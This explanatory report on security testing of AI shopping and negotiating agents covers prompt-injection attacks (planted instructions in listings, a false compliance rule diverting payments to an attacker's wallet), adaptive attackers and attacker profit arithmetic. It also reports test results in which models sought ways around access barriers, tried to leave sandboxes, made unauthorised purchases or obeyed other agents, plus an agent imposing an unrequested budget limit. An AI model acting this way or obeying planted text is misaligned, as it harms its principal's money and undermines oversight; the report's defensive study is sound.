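# Why AI agents that handle real transactions and negotiations need security testing beyond safety evaluation

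## How does an AI agent carry out a purchase or a negotiation?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that produces text and also uses tools to take actions such as browsing, messaging or paying. Agentic commerce is buying, selling or negotiating in which an AI agent acts for at least one party. The agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for, whose money is at stake. The counterparty is the other side of the deal, which may be a shop, a private seller or another agent. By late 2026, Meta, OpenAI, Google and xAI had agents that could place orders with online shops, and the large card networks had begun to adapt their systems to these agents.

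Developers run safety evaluations on AI agents to test whether a model causes or assists harm, for example by complying with dangerous requests. Security testing checks whether a system still does its job when someone is trying to make it fail. Sellers have a reason to make a shopping agent fail because they earn more when it overpays, and thieves have one because they profit when it sends money to the wrong account. Their chances of success depend on what the agent reads before a purchase and how much it can do before a human reviews its actions.

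### The stages of a transaction

An AI agent makes a purchase in much the same stages as a person does, but at most of those stages it acts on text written by someone other than its principal.

| Stage | What the agent reads | Who wrote it | What the agent can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | The request, saved preferences | The principal | Nothing outside the conversation |
| Search | Listings, reviews, adverts, search results | Sellers, reviewers, advertisers | Little, unless it logs in to an account |
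| Comparison | The same pages, and its own notes on them | Mostly sellers | Which options the principal sees |
| Bargaining | Offers and messages | The counterparty | Offers, disclosures and acceptances made in the principal's name |
| Authority to pay | Spending limits, approvals, the contents of the basket | The principal and the merchant | The summary that the principal approves |
| Payment | Checkout pages or payment instructions | The merchant or its payment company | The principal's balance |
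| After the sale | Confirmations, delivery notices, refund terms | The merchant and the carrier | Returns, refund claims and disputes |

*Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?* (2026) describes how Reuters journalists took an agent through a purchase from beginning to end in November 2026. They gave Muse, Meta's personal agent, a budget of $200 and asked it to buy gifts for five fictional relatives, with delivery by 23 November. Muse first asked about the recipients and the budget. It then set a $60 limit for a pair of athletic shoes, to keep the total under $200, and suggested only Skechers. It suggested Nike and Adidas only after the journalists told it to raise the shoe budget, although both brands sell plenty of shoes for less than $60. Muse had narrowed its principal's options before any money moved, by setting a limit nobody had asked for.

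Agents buy from online shops in two main ways. Some use the shop's web pages as a person would, adding items to the basket and filling in forms. Others use a commerce protocol, an agreed format that gives the agent direct access to the shop's checkout. Forter sells fraud prevention to merchants, and its *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports that 80% of agent orders on its network in the week of 23 November went through store pages and 20% through a protocol. In early September, only 15% had gone through store pages. Muse, an agent that uses store pages, first appeared on the network later that month and was placing about half of all agent orders there by late November. An agent that uses store pages takes in whatever is on them, including reviews and adverts that the shop did not write.

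In Walmart's variant, the seller does the searching. PYMNTS's *Walmart Turns to Meta’s Muse to Power Black Friday* (2026) explains that Muse, the buyer's agent, passes the customer's shopping list to Walmart, and Walmart's own system finds matching products. This is quick, and Muse doesn't have to navigate the website, but it compares only products that the seller's system has picked.

Most shop purchases involve no bargaining because the price is fixed. Where the price is open, as with services, second-hand goods or business supplies, the agent exchanges messages with the counterparty in ordinary language. It can make an offer, accept one, or accidentally reveal how much its principal would pay. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agentic-commerce security, describes a formal version for deals between two agents. In the Agent Commerce Protocol of the blockchain company Virtuals,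 the agents first agree terms and sign a proof of the agreement. Escrow then holds the payment and the goods or work. A third agent, the evaluator, judges whether the delivery meets the terms, and the escrow releases or returns the money accordingly. The evaluator lets agents trade things whose quality is a matter of judgement, such as a written report. Mao and colleagues point out that it also gives a dishonest party one more agent to corrupt.

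Next the agent needs authority to pay. In the Reuters test, Muse asked before completing each purchase. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November for US subscribers to its Pro plan, has a more formal procedure. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI promises a security check for every purchase, and The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* describes the steps. The user adds a card once, then before each purchase reviews the items, the total and the selected card, and confirms with a fingerprint or face scan. The confirmation leaves a record of what the user authorised. The payment industry calls a signed, machine-readable record of this kind a mandate. The card network then issues a payment token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, so that neither the agent nor the merchant handles the real card details.

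Payment leads to settlement, the final transfer of money, after which reversal is difficult or impossible. How soon settlement happens depends on the payment method. ChatGPT Wallet preserves the card's existing protections for eligible disputes, such as a claim over a defective item. Blockchain payments usually have no comparable protections. x402, one protocol for blockchain payments, builds payment into an ordinary web request. The agent requests data from a server, the server returns a price and payment instructions, and the agent pays and repeats the request, with no person involved.

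Muse bought Nike sneakers for $68 from Dick's Sporting Goods, headphones for $33.73 from Best Buy and three other gifts, staying within the $200 limit. It got stuck 11 times while finalising purchases; several retailers block outside agents. Two of the five gifts arrived by the deadline, two came a day later, and one had still not arrived when Reuters published on 30 November. Tracing a missing parcel is still mostly left to the merchant and the customer. Under ChatGPT Wallet, merchants keep control of delivery, returns and customer service.

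### Prompt injection

In prompt injection, someone places instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page or a message, so that the agent follows them instead of its principal's. Suppose a shopper asks an agent to compare three kettles, and one of the product pages includes a line asking any AI assistant that reads it to mention penguins. The agent compares the kettles but also mentions penguins. That remark is harmless, but an instruction about which kettle to recommend or where to send the payment would work the same way.

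The weakness comes from the way a language model takes in text. Software splits all of it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and feeds them to the model as one long sequence. That sequence includes the developer's standing instructions, the principal's request and the contents of the web page. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give the page less authority than the principal. This training makes injections fail more often, but it produces only a learned tendency, which can fail when the wording or the setting is unfamiliar. A language model has no equivalent of the separation available in a conventional database, where a programmer can send the command and the customer's data separately and the database will not execute the data, whatever characters it contains.

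An agent also can't solve the problem by ignoring every instruction it finds on a page. A shop may tell buyers to choose a size before adding shoes to the basket, and an agent that ignored this instruction because it came from a stranger couldn't buy the shoes. The agent therefore has to judge, case by case, which instructions serve its principal's task, using the same model that the attacker is trying to mislead.

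Mao and colleagues list three places where such instructions can reach a financial agent: the news, market data and social media posts it follows; the descriptive text attached to blockchain tokens and contracts; and the messages of other agents. Some agents also keep a long-term memory, and planted text that gets into it can influence purchases in later sessions. Some deceptive pages contain no injection. For example, a listing that exaggerates a kettle's capacity misinforms the agent, as it would a human buyer, but doesn't give it instructions.

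### Four levels of autonomy

How much damage a misled agent can do depends partly on what it may do without asking. Mao and colleagues distinguish four levels.

At Level 0 (advisory), the agent analyses and recommends, and humans take every action. Someone who asks a chatbot to compare headphones and then orders a pair herself is using a Level 0 agent.

At Level 1 (supervised), the agent can propose transactions and carry out types that a human has already approved, within strict limits, while humans decide the exceptions. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* describes a function that fits this level: Amazon's assistant Rufus watches a product's price and buys it once the price falls to a figure the customer has set. ChatGPT Wallet is also closest to Level 1, though it is a little stricter than the definition because a person confirms every purchase.

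At Level 2, delegated, the agent makes a broad range of transactions on its own within a policy, and humans review them from time to time. Muse came close to this at Walmart on 23 November 2026. According to etailment's *Walmart* (2026), customers set a spending limit and approval rules in a separate agent profile, and Muse may complete the checkout by itself within them, though Walmart can still demand an extra approval. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) lists the available limits as $50, $100 or $200. The scheme is an invitation-only trial, and Walmart requires human approval for every agent purchase outside it. The same agent can therefore work at different levels in different shops.

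At Level 3 (fully autonomous), humans set only general goals and constraints and do not oversee individual transactions. The survey's example is OpenClaw, an open-source framework people use to run agents that hold the keys to a cryptocurrency wallet and trade from it.

Mao and colleagues focus on Levels 2 and 3 because, they argue, these levels bring risks that supervised settings do not. That seems right for unauthorised payments but less so for bad choices, since a supervised agent still selects what its principal gets to approve, as Muse did with the shoes.

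The industry is starting cautiously. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Visa expected agents to ask consumers to approve most purchases at first. OpenAI expects that users will eventually approve purchases in advance, by amount, category or period.

### How many people use them

The use of AI agents for research is growing fast, but its starting level is hard to measure. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that AI traffic to US retail sites on Cyber Monday, 30 November, was 91% higher than a year before. The figure counts shoppers who reached a shop's site by clicking a link in an AI tool, according to Search Engine Journal's *Cyber Monday AI Visits Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic* (2026). Adobe does not disclose what share of all visits they made up. The consultancy Bain, using Similarweb data, put AI assistants at less than 1% of retailers'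 web traffic in November (Wahba, *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, 2026).

It isn't clear that AI-referred visitors buy more. Adobe found them 72% more likely to buy than other visitors on Cyber Monday. The analytics company Quantum Metric found the reverse for the five days before. In its figures, which appear in etailment's *KI-Shopping* (2026), 3.01% of AI-referred visits ended in a purchase, against 3.82% of all retail visits. In any case, a click from a chatbot followed by an ordinary checkout is Level 0, so neither company's figures measure what agents do when they pay.

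Forter reports 197 times as many agent orders in the days around Black Friday as in the 2025 peak season. But it publishes no absolute counts, and a multiple that large mostly shows how few agent orders there were in 2025. Accertify, another fraud-prevention company, found that agents had placed orders at 55% of the retailers it studied but made up well under 1% of purchases, according to Coin-Turk's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı*. Salesforce reports that 8% of US shoppers use agents for purchases. Both figures can be right if most of those shoppers buy through an agent only occasionally. In China, 39% of shoppers have bought something through an agent, according to the payments company Global Payments.

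Coin-Turk also cites the data company Allium, which counted 68.3 million blockchain payments by agents in the third quarter of 2026, worth $3.7 million in total, or an average of about five cents each.

Survey results on AI purchasing vary with how much control the question gives the agent. The marketing agency Croud found 69% of Americans open to AI purchasing on their behalf, according to MediaPost's *Study* (2026). Accenture surveyed 4,048 US consumers in August and September. ConsumerAffairs' *Nearly 3 in 10 shoppers trust AI more than themselves* reports that 73% were open to working with a shopping agent, 22% would let it decide what to buy, and 8% would let it buy independently. Of 1,000 holiday gift buyers surveyed by Samsung Ads, half would let an assistant complete a purchase, but only 13% would do so without reviewing the order, according to Search Engine Journal's *Shoppers Let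 AI Shop But Want The Final Say, Data Shows*. Even among 2,000 adults who already shop with AI, the marketing company Zeta found that 88% used it to compare products, prices or reviews, but only 9% would let it buy gifts unreviewed, according to The Paypers' *Zeta survey on AI holiday shopping*.

Okta, which sells identity-checking software, found a higher share in a survey cited by Digiday, with 31% saying they were likely to let an agent finish a purchase without review. Visa and the pollster Morning Consult surveyed 2,000 US consumers in January and February. According to The Paypers, 38% were comfortable with an autonomous purchase, yet 60% would not let an agent spend any amount without prior approval. Nearly all these companies sell something to the industry they are asking about, so there is some reason to doubt the exact percentages. But every survey that asked about both comparing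 and paying found a gap between people's willingness to let an agent do each.

Enthusiasm for shopping with AI may not be rising, either. When Bank of America asked Americans the same question in 2025 and 2026, the share with no plans to use AI for holiday shopping rose from 49% to 72%, according to *Tech companies want AI to shop for you* (Sataua, 2026). The bank asked about intentions and has no data on what people then did.

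Businesses seem more willing to let AI agents bargain. In the same Visa survey, 53% of 512 US business decision-makers said they would let an agent negotiate prices or terms directly with another company's agent. The survey does not show how many have done so.

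## What do current safety and security evaluations of agents measure?

Developers already test for some ways an agent could lose its principal's money. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of the model it released that September, includes the rate at which the model made unauthorised transactions. Anthropic (2026) publishes similar cards and summaries for its Claude models, with detailed results on prompt injection. Most tests in these reports fall into four categories: refusal of harmful requests, dangerous capabilities, misaligned behaviour, and resistance to prompt injection. The last two come closest to covering the problems of an agent that shops or bargains.

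### Refusal of harmful requests

Refusal tests treat the user as the suspected wrongdoer. Testers send the model requests that break the developer's rules, or tasks that do so if the model is an agent, and count how often it declines or answers safely. Anthropic gave Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October 2026, 61 forbidden cyber requests, such as writing malware, and ran each one ten times. Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of the time. A model could get a perfect score on that test by refusing everything, so Anthropic also sent 61 sensitive but permitted security requests, and Haiku 5.5 helped with 98.9% of them. In another test, Haiku 5.5 controlled a computer and was told to carry out 112 harmful tasks, such as collecting people's data without permission. It refused 82.6% of them.

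Users who are refused often rephrase the request. A prompt written to get round a model's refusals is called a jailbreak, and OpenAI tests for jailbreaks in two ways. The first uses a fixed set of prompts that worked, or were meant to work, on older models. The second uses automated attackers that change their strategy over several turns in response to the model's answers. If an attacker is allowed ten attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

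OpenAI also scores both what agents do and what they write, and its tests include requests for help with fraud. These tests protect people a dishonest user might cheat, but they provide no evidence about cases where a seller cheats an honest user.

### Dangerous capabilities

Capability tests measure what a model could do if it tried, so developers usually run them with product safeguards switched off. The tests don't include an attacker. Developers count the tasks the model completes and compare that number with a threshold for stronger precautions.

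In ExploitGym, a computer security test, the agent gets a known software flaw and must turn it into a working attack that reads a secret stored outside the area the agent may access. Anthropic counts only attacks that use the given flaw, because agents sometimes find a different way in. Anthropic considers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model from September 2026, the strongest at cyber tasks of any models it had released by then. Other tests in this family concern biological weapons and the automation of AI research.

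A shopper can learn little from any of these scores, because a model that can break into a server may still buy the wrong item. The scores are more useful for judging what a hostile agent on the other side of a deal might be able to do.

### Misaligned behaviour

Misalignment tests measure how often a model acts against its instructions or its developer's intentions when no one is attacking it. Testers build a scenario that gives the agent an incentive or an easy opportunity to misbehave, run the agent through it, and record the share of runs that end in a forbidden outcome.

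In one such test, OpenAI placed its models in simulated office jobs just after they had hit a barrier, such as an error denying access. The right response was to respect the barrier. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in 19%. In a comparable Anthropic test, a Claude model invents scenarios meant to tempt another Claude model out of its sandbox, the closed-off computer environment in which agents usually work. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, tried to cross a boundary in 1.5% of cases, and Anthropic rated all of these attempts low in severity.

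OpenAI runs the test most directly relevant to agentic commerce in simulated workplace applications, including email, web browsing and sales software. The tasks contain ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but each can be completed safely. OpenAI records several kinds of bad outcome, including unauthorised transactions. It runs the tasks twice, the second time giving the model a confirmation policy that lists the actions, including purchases, that need the user's approval first. Users get this second setup by default.

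| Model | Unauthorised transactions without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The percentages for Luna, Terra and Sol without the policy are higher than those models' overall rates of bad outcomes, so the percentages presumably cover only the tasks in which a transaction could go wrong. OpenAI deliberately made the tasks difficult, so one in three is not an estimate of how often Luna's ordinary purchases would be unauthorised.

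Astra does far better than the other models when it has no policy to follow, but when every model has the policy, its failure rate is barely lower than Terra's. The policy, a written instruction about when to ask, prevented most of the older models' failures, but the newest model still failed in about one run in 23. This is good evidence that developers take unauthorised spending seriously, and that telling a model to check with its user doesn't ensure it always will.

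The test does not catch purchases that the user should not have approved. Muse's shoe purchase in the Reuters trial would pass because Muse asked before buying.

OpenAI has also begun to test how its models respond to other agents. It gave an agent a browsing task and a simulated message board where messages from other agents encouraged it to disclose private information, promise future favours or approve illicit access. One model, Sol, engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Another, Astra, engaged in 27% and followed them in none. A counterparty might make similar requests of a negotiating agent, but it would also read the agent's replies and change its approach. The test did not include this because the messages were posted before the run began.

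OpenAI warns that a model may behave better in tests like these if it recognises that it is being tested, and that a rate of zero in one setting does not show that the model is reliable in others.

### Resistance to prompt injection

In a prompt injection test, the tester acts as an outside attacker. The agent gets a legitimate task, and the tester plants instructions in a web page, an email or a tool's output and checks whether the agent carries them out. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result.

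Anthropic and OpenAI both report results on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. The benchmark's attacks come from the company's Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) Arena. In indirect prompt injection, the attack is placed in material from a third party. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a large public competition in this kind of attack, which Gray Swan also ran. Their co-authors include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes that test AI, so the method has fairly wide backing.

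The version OpenAI used has 1,810 selected attacks, covering coding, tool use and computer use (operating a screen by clicking and typing). The attackers' goals include stealing or destroying data, compromising systems and making unauthorised financial transactions. The table gives the chance that at least one of 15 attempts on a scenario succeeds.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Results published | Source |
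|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.2% | October 2026 | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | September 2026 | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | July 2026 | Schneier on Security |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | July 2026 | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | September 2026 | OpenAI |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7.1% | October 2026 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | July 2026 | Schneier on Security |
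| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.0% | October 2026 | Anthropic |

The July figures come from a passage on Anthropic's Opus 5 quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice, with different results. The two companies may have used different attacks or settings, and OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards enabled while Anthropic tested the Claude models without its extra protections. A gap of a few points between two rows therefore means little. The fall from one generation to the next is much larger and appears in both companies' results.

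The success rates behind these averages vary widely with how the agent works. In Anthropic's breakdown of the 7.1% for Haiku 5.5, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 0.2% of coding scenarios, 4.0% of tool-use scenarios and 24.4% of scenarios where the model operated a computer through its screen. Anthropic recommends Haiku 5.5 for high-volume work and browser use, which makes it a plausible choice for a cheap shopping agent. Most agent orders on Forter's network in late November went through store pages, where an agent may have to operate the screen in roughly the same way. Using a commerce protocol looks more like tool use and might therefore be safer, but the comparison is loose because Gray Swan's scenarios are not shops.

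#### What repeated attempts do to the score

A success rate means little without the number of attempts behind it. Suppose each attempt on an agent has the same probability *p* of working, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of *k* attempts works is then

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

On Gray Swan's benchmark, a single attack attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. The measured figure was 2.0%. It is lower because some scenarios are vulnerable to several attacks and others to none, and more attempts on the invulnerable ones don't raise the success rate.

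VentureBeat reported on older tests, from February 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen. Without safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a constrained coding environment, 200 attempts produced no successes.

By September, results were very different. Anthropic ran Shade, an adaptive attack tool made by Gray Swan, against Claude Fable 5.1 in 14 computer-use scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Two of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, a rate of 0.07%. The successes came in different scenarios, so an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded in one scenario out of seven. Which rate matters depends on how many attempts an attacker gets, and a seller with a popular listing gets one every time an agent reads it. If 10,000 agents read a page whose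 hidden instructions work 0.07% of the time, about seven will follow them. An attacker would presumably keep using whichever attack had worked, so the number could be higher.

#### Whether the attackers adapt

The attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark date from the first months of 2026, before OpenAI released Astra. The list is fixed, so nobody changed the attacks after seeing how Astra responded. A fixed list makes results easier to compare, but real attackers can study the product they are targeting.

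Developers have therefore added automated attackers that learn. Anthropic had Gray Swan train one against earlier Claude models and then ran it 200 times on each of 54 coding and computer-use scenarios. It succeeded in 58% of its attempts on coding tasks against Haiku 4.5 and in less than 0.1% against Haiku 5.5. The result for Haiku 5.5 is impressive, but the attacker may have learned weaknesses specific to the older models it trained against.

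According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI trained its automated attacker, GPT-Red, through self-play, in which a system improves by competing against versions of itself or a partner. In the August results, 3.77% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol worked. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79%, which means 0.21% worked. However, OpenAI used the same approach to train Astra's defences, and a model should do well against the kind of opponent it has practised on. The 8.5% from Gray Swan's benchmark is a more independent check, but it isn't directly comparable because it counts 15 attempts.

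TechRepublic also notes that these percentages apply to OpenAI's test environments, not to the probability of a breach in a working product. That probability depends on how many pages contain attacks, how skilful the attackers are and what other safeguards limit the agent's access to money.

#### Browsing

Anthropic tests web browsing separately. In an early test, it gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, followed 8.0% of the attacks with no safeguards and 1.4% with the newest ones. VentureBeat reported that in a later test, from May 2026, the rate for Opus 4.8 was 31.5% without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The attacks and environments may well have become harder, so the higher rate without safeguards doesn't necessarily mean the newer model was weaker. The results show how much of an agent's resistance can come from the software around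 the model. A firm that builds a shopping agent on the model without equivalent safeguards cannot assume it will get the lower rate.

Opus 5 followed in July. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks across 129 browser scenarios, and notes that OpenAI had conceded the previous December that the problem might never be fully solved. Zero out of 129 is a strong result, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of the situations an agent meets, it would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. The scenarios are not a random sample, because Anthropic chose them.

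#### Payment and bargaining

Some injection tests involve payment. The Gray Swan attacks that OpenAI used include attempts to trigger unauthorised transactions, but the published 8.5% success rate averages these with attempts at data theft, destruction and other goals. A bank or retailer can't tell from it how often the attacks triggered a transaction.

Tests of bargaining are harder to find, and none of the tests above scores the price an agent obtained for its principal. An injection test counts an attack as successful when the agent takes a harmful action specified in the planted text. It doesn't count an agent that overpays because of an exaggerated product description or accepts a poor offer because the seller was persuasive, since neither agent followed a planted instruction.

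### Benchmarks and guidance from outside the developers

Public tests of injection attacks have included payments since at least 2024, when Debenedetti and colleagues released AgentDojo. It contains 97 tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, a Slack account, travel booking and a bank account. In the banking tasks, the agent might have to pay a bill described in a file, while text planted in that file tells it to send money to the attacker instead. AgentDojo scores separately whether the agent finished the user's task and whether the attacker got what they wanted. Separate scores are useful because an agent can pay the bill correctly and also send money to the attacker. The first published results are for models that developers replaced long ago, so the benchmark's design is now more useful than those results.

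AgentDojo's banking tasks involve payments with a known correct answer. The bill gives an amount and a recipient, and the agent either pays that amount to that recipient or doesn't. Choosing among 30 pairs of headphones or deciding whether a plumber's quote is reasonable has no such answer to check against, which is probably one reason security benchmarks don't cover these decisions.

The American government has contributed largely through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. According to Anthropic, the centre helped create the Gray Swan benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, and has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Because of its involvement, the main published measure of prompt injection does not rely only on the claims of companies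 selling models, although those companies still choose which results to publish.

OWASP, a software security non-profit, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The document lists risks such as the hijacking of an agent's goals, the misuse of its tools and insecure communication between agents. A security team can use the list to decide what to test, but it includes no tasks or scoring, so a company that has followed it still needs to measure how its own agent performs.

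### Coverage by stage of a transaction

The table shows how far each of the four test families covers each stage of a purchase or negotiation. "Covered" means that at least one test described above directly scores the main failure that the family is designed to detect at that stage. "Partly" means that the tests catch some failures at that stage or use similar material, and "absent" means that none of them is relevant to it. The marks are a judgement about the kind of test, not about how well any model did.

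| Stage | Refusal of harmful requests | Dangerous capabilities | Misaligned behaviour | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need | Partly: harmful requests | Absent | Partly: ambiguous instructions | Absent |
| Search | Absent | Absent | Absent | Covered: instructions hidden in web pages |
| Comparison | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly: the same pages, but not the quality of the choice |
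| Bargaining | Absent | Absent | Partly: unapproved messages and disclosures | Partly: instructions in messages, but not the price |
| Authority to pay | Absent | Absent | Covered: purchases made without the required approval | Partly: attacks that lead to unauthorised transactions |
| Payment | Partly: requests for help with fraud | Absent | Partly: unauthorised payments, but not overpayment | Covered: payments that an attacker triggers |
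| After the sale | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly: instructions in emails, but not refunds or disputes |

The need, comparison, bargaining and post-sale stages have no "covered" mark. Two newer kinds of test address comparison and bargaining. A benchmark from Visa examines how agents handle purchases, and profit-driven red teaming scores an attacker by how much money it makes from the agent.

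## Why can an agent pass those evaluations and still lose its user's money?

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a used laptop for no more than $500. Similar laptops sell for about $350. The seller falsely claims that the battery is almost new, that another buyer is coming at five o'clock and that $450 is the lowest possible price. The agent presents the offer, the user approves it and the agent pays.

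This agent would pass the tests in the previous section because the request was harmless, the agent stayed within the limit and asked before paying, and the seller planted no instructions. The user still paid about $100 too much for a laptop with a worn battery.

### The case for a separate kind of test

The first of the argument's five premises is that the victim is the agent's own user, who may not notice the loss. In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran prompt injection attacks in a simulated online shop and sorted them by intended victim: the user, a seller or the platform. The attackers could write only what ordinary participants can write, such as reviews and product details. The attacks on users tried to make the agent buy something unwanted, tamper with an order, or disclose personal or payment data. They succeeded in about half of all runs, and the shopping task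 was usually unaffected. The agents ran on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced, so the success rate is out of date, but users can still miss these attacks. For example, a user who checks only that the right kettle arrived won't learn that the agent also gave away her address.

The harm can lie in the result of a deal even when every message leading to it looks innocent. Sellers often mention other buyers, sometimes truthfully, so a filter that blocked such messages would block honest sellers too. *Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines an attack by its outcome, as any strategy that reliably makes the agent's results worse, whatever it looks like. In the paper's simulated bargaining, some agents accepted deals that left them worse off than walking away. Not all the successful messages looked innocent, though. Several posed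 as official notices from the test system, and the paper's own analysis labelled one of these a prompt injection, which a good injection filter might have caught.

Third, the attacker earns money only by succeeding, and so has a reason to adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), an automated attacker that searched for better prompts beat each of two simple defences more than 95% of the time. One defence, spotlighting, marks the text the model should trust. The other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the model stays focused on the request.

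*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks on AgentDojo's tasks and finds a smaller but still large gap. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the highest success rate, averaged across defences, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Several of the defences that did best against the fixed attacks let through up to half of the adaptive ones. Companies are unlikely to run a shopping agent on models this weak, and the size of the gap may differ on stronger ones. Adaptive attacks should still succeed at least as often as fixed ones, because an attacker who finds nothing better can go back to the fixed list. A seller who is bargaining with an agent also gets useful feedback, since each counteroffer shows which claims are working.

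Fourth, some payments are irreversible unless the recipient agrees to return the money. A company can restore deleted files from a backup, but it can't undo a blockchain payment. Mao and colleagues criticise research on language-model security for often treating finance as just another use case and overlooking this difference. Escrow would help, but they cite an unaudited figure of more than $3 million in deals between agents on the Virtuals platform that had no escrow or verification.

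*Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) describes an attack of this sort. An agent booking a business trip looks for a payment service in a marketplace. One service's description includes a false compliance rule that directs payments to the attacker's wallet. The agent follows the rule, and the user loses the money. The attack worked against several widely used commercial models, although others refused it. If a developer fixes such a weakness only after complaints, the first victims have already lost their money, which is a reason to look for it before release.

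The last premise is that an attacker can use one weakness against many copies of an agent. A trick that fools one human buyer may not fool the next, but copies of an agent share a model and often the same standing instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of one email, sent to a thousand inboxes, that compromises every agent asked to summarise it. "Every" is too strong, because a model's responses vary and the same attack can work on one attempt and fail on the next, but the attacker doesn't need every copy. Muse places about half of the agent orders on Forter's network, so a seller who found a weakness in it could reach a large part of the market.

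Some attacks also carry over from one agent to another. Gray Swan selected the attacks in its benchmark partly because they do. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) includes a test in which the attacker refines deceptive pages on one agent, then uses them on another without further practice.

If the premises are right, a test of an agent that handles transactions needs an opponent who gains from the agent's mistakes, and it needs to score the results in money. The losses could still be small, since their size depends on whether attackers gain enough from causing them to justify the effort.

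### The attacker's arithmetic

An attacker who plants a misleading listing doesn't need any particular victim. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026), a position paper, assumes that criminals with AI agents will try to maximise their total profit across many victims, instead of the damage to one. On the same assumption, a planted listing pays when

*N* × *p* × *g* > *c*

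where *N* is the number of agents that read the listing, *p* is the share of them it misleads, *g* is the attacker's gain from each success and *c* is the cost of the whole attempt.

Suppose 100,000 agents read the listing, it misleads 0.5% of them, the attacker makes $20 from each misled agent, and the attempt costs $500. The attacker then makes $10,000 from 500 agents, or $9,500 after costs. The table changes one of these assumptions at a time.

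| Case | Agents misled | Takings | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 500 | $10,000 | $9,500 profit |
| Success rate falls to 0.1% | 100 | $2,000 | $1,500 profit |
| Gain falls to 50 cents | 500 | $250 | $250 loss |
| Cost rises to $15,000 | 500 | $10,000 | $5,000 loss |
| Only 2,000 agents read the listing | 10 | $200 | $300 loss |

The two success rates in the table are realistic for planted instructions. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that a single attempt from Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.1%, which would bring the attacker $62,000. In September, the rate for Fable 5.1 was 0.1% on a larger set of attacks. The table's other numbers are invented, and the benchmark's attackers had goals such as stealing data, which an agent may guard more closely than $20 of its principal's money.

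A developer could fairly describe a 0.5% attack success rate as 99.5% resistance. At that rate, one user's expected loss is only 10 cents each time the agent reads the listing (0.5% of $20), but the attacker makes 500 sales from 100,000 readings. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it similarly warned that a 1% success rate against browser agents still meant meaningful risk. The user's expected loss may also rise. If the attack is profitable, other sellers will copy it, and an agent comparing 30 products may then read several planted listings in one search.

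With the other numbers unchanged, the attacker breaks even at a success rate of 0.025%, or one agent in 4,000. Very few published tests could detect a rate that low, because ruling out a higher rate with 95% confidence would take about 12,000 attempts with no successes.

The gain *g* is what the attacker receives, which may be far less than the damage done. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) examines agents that trade shares based on a news feed. A false item costs less than a cent to generate, and each agent it misleads places about $16,000 of trades in the attacker's chosen direction. The attacker could make only about $10 per agent by trading ahead of them. Even that requires capital and access to a broker, so the real cost is much more than a cent. A thief who diverts a payment keeps all of it, so thieves are probably the more likely attackers.

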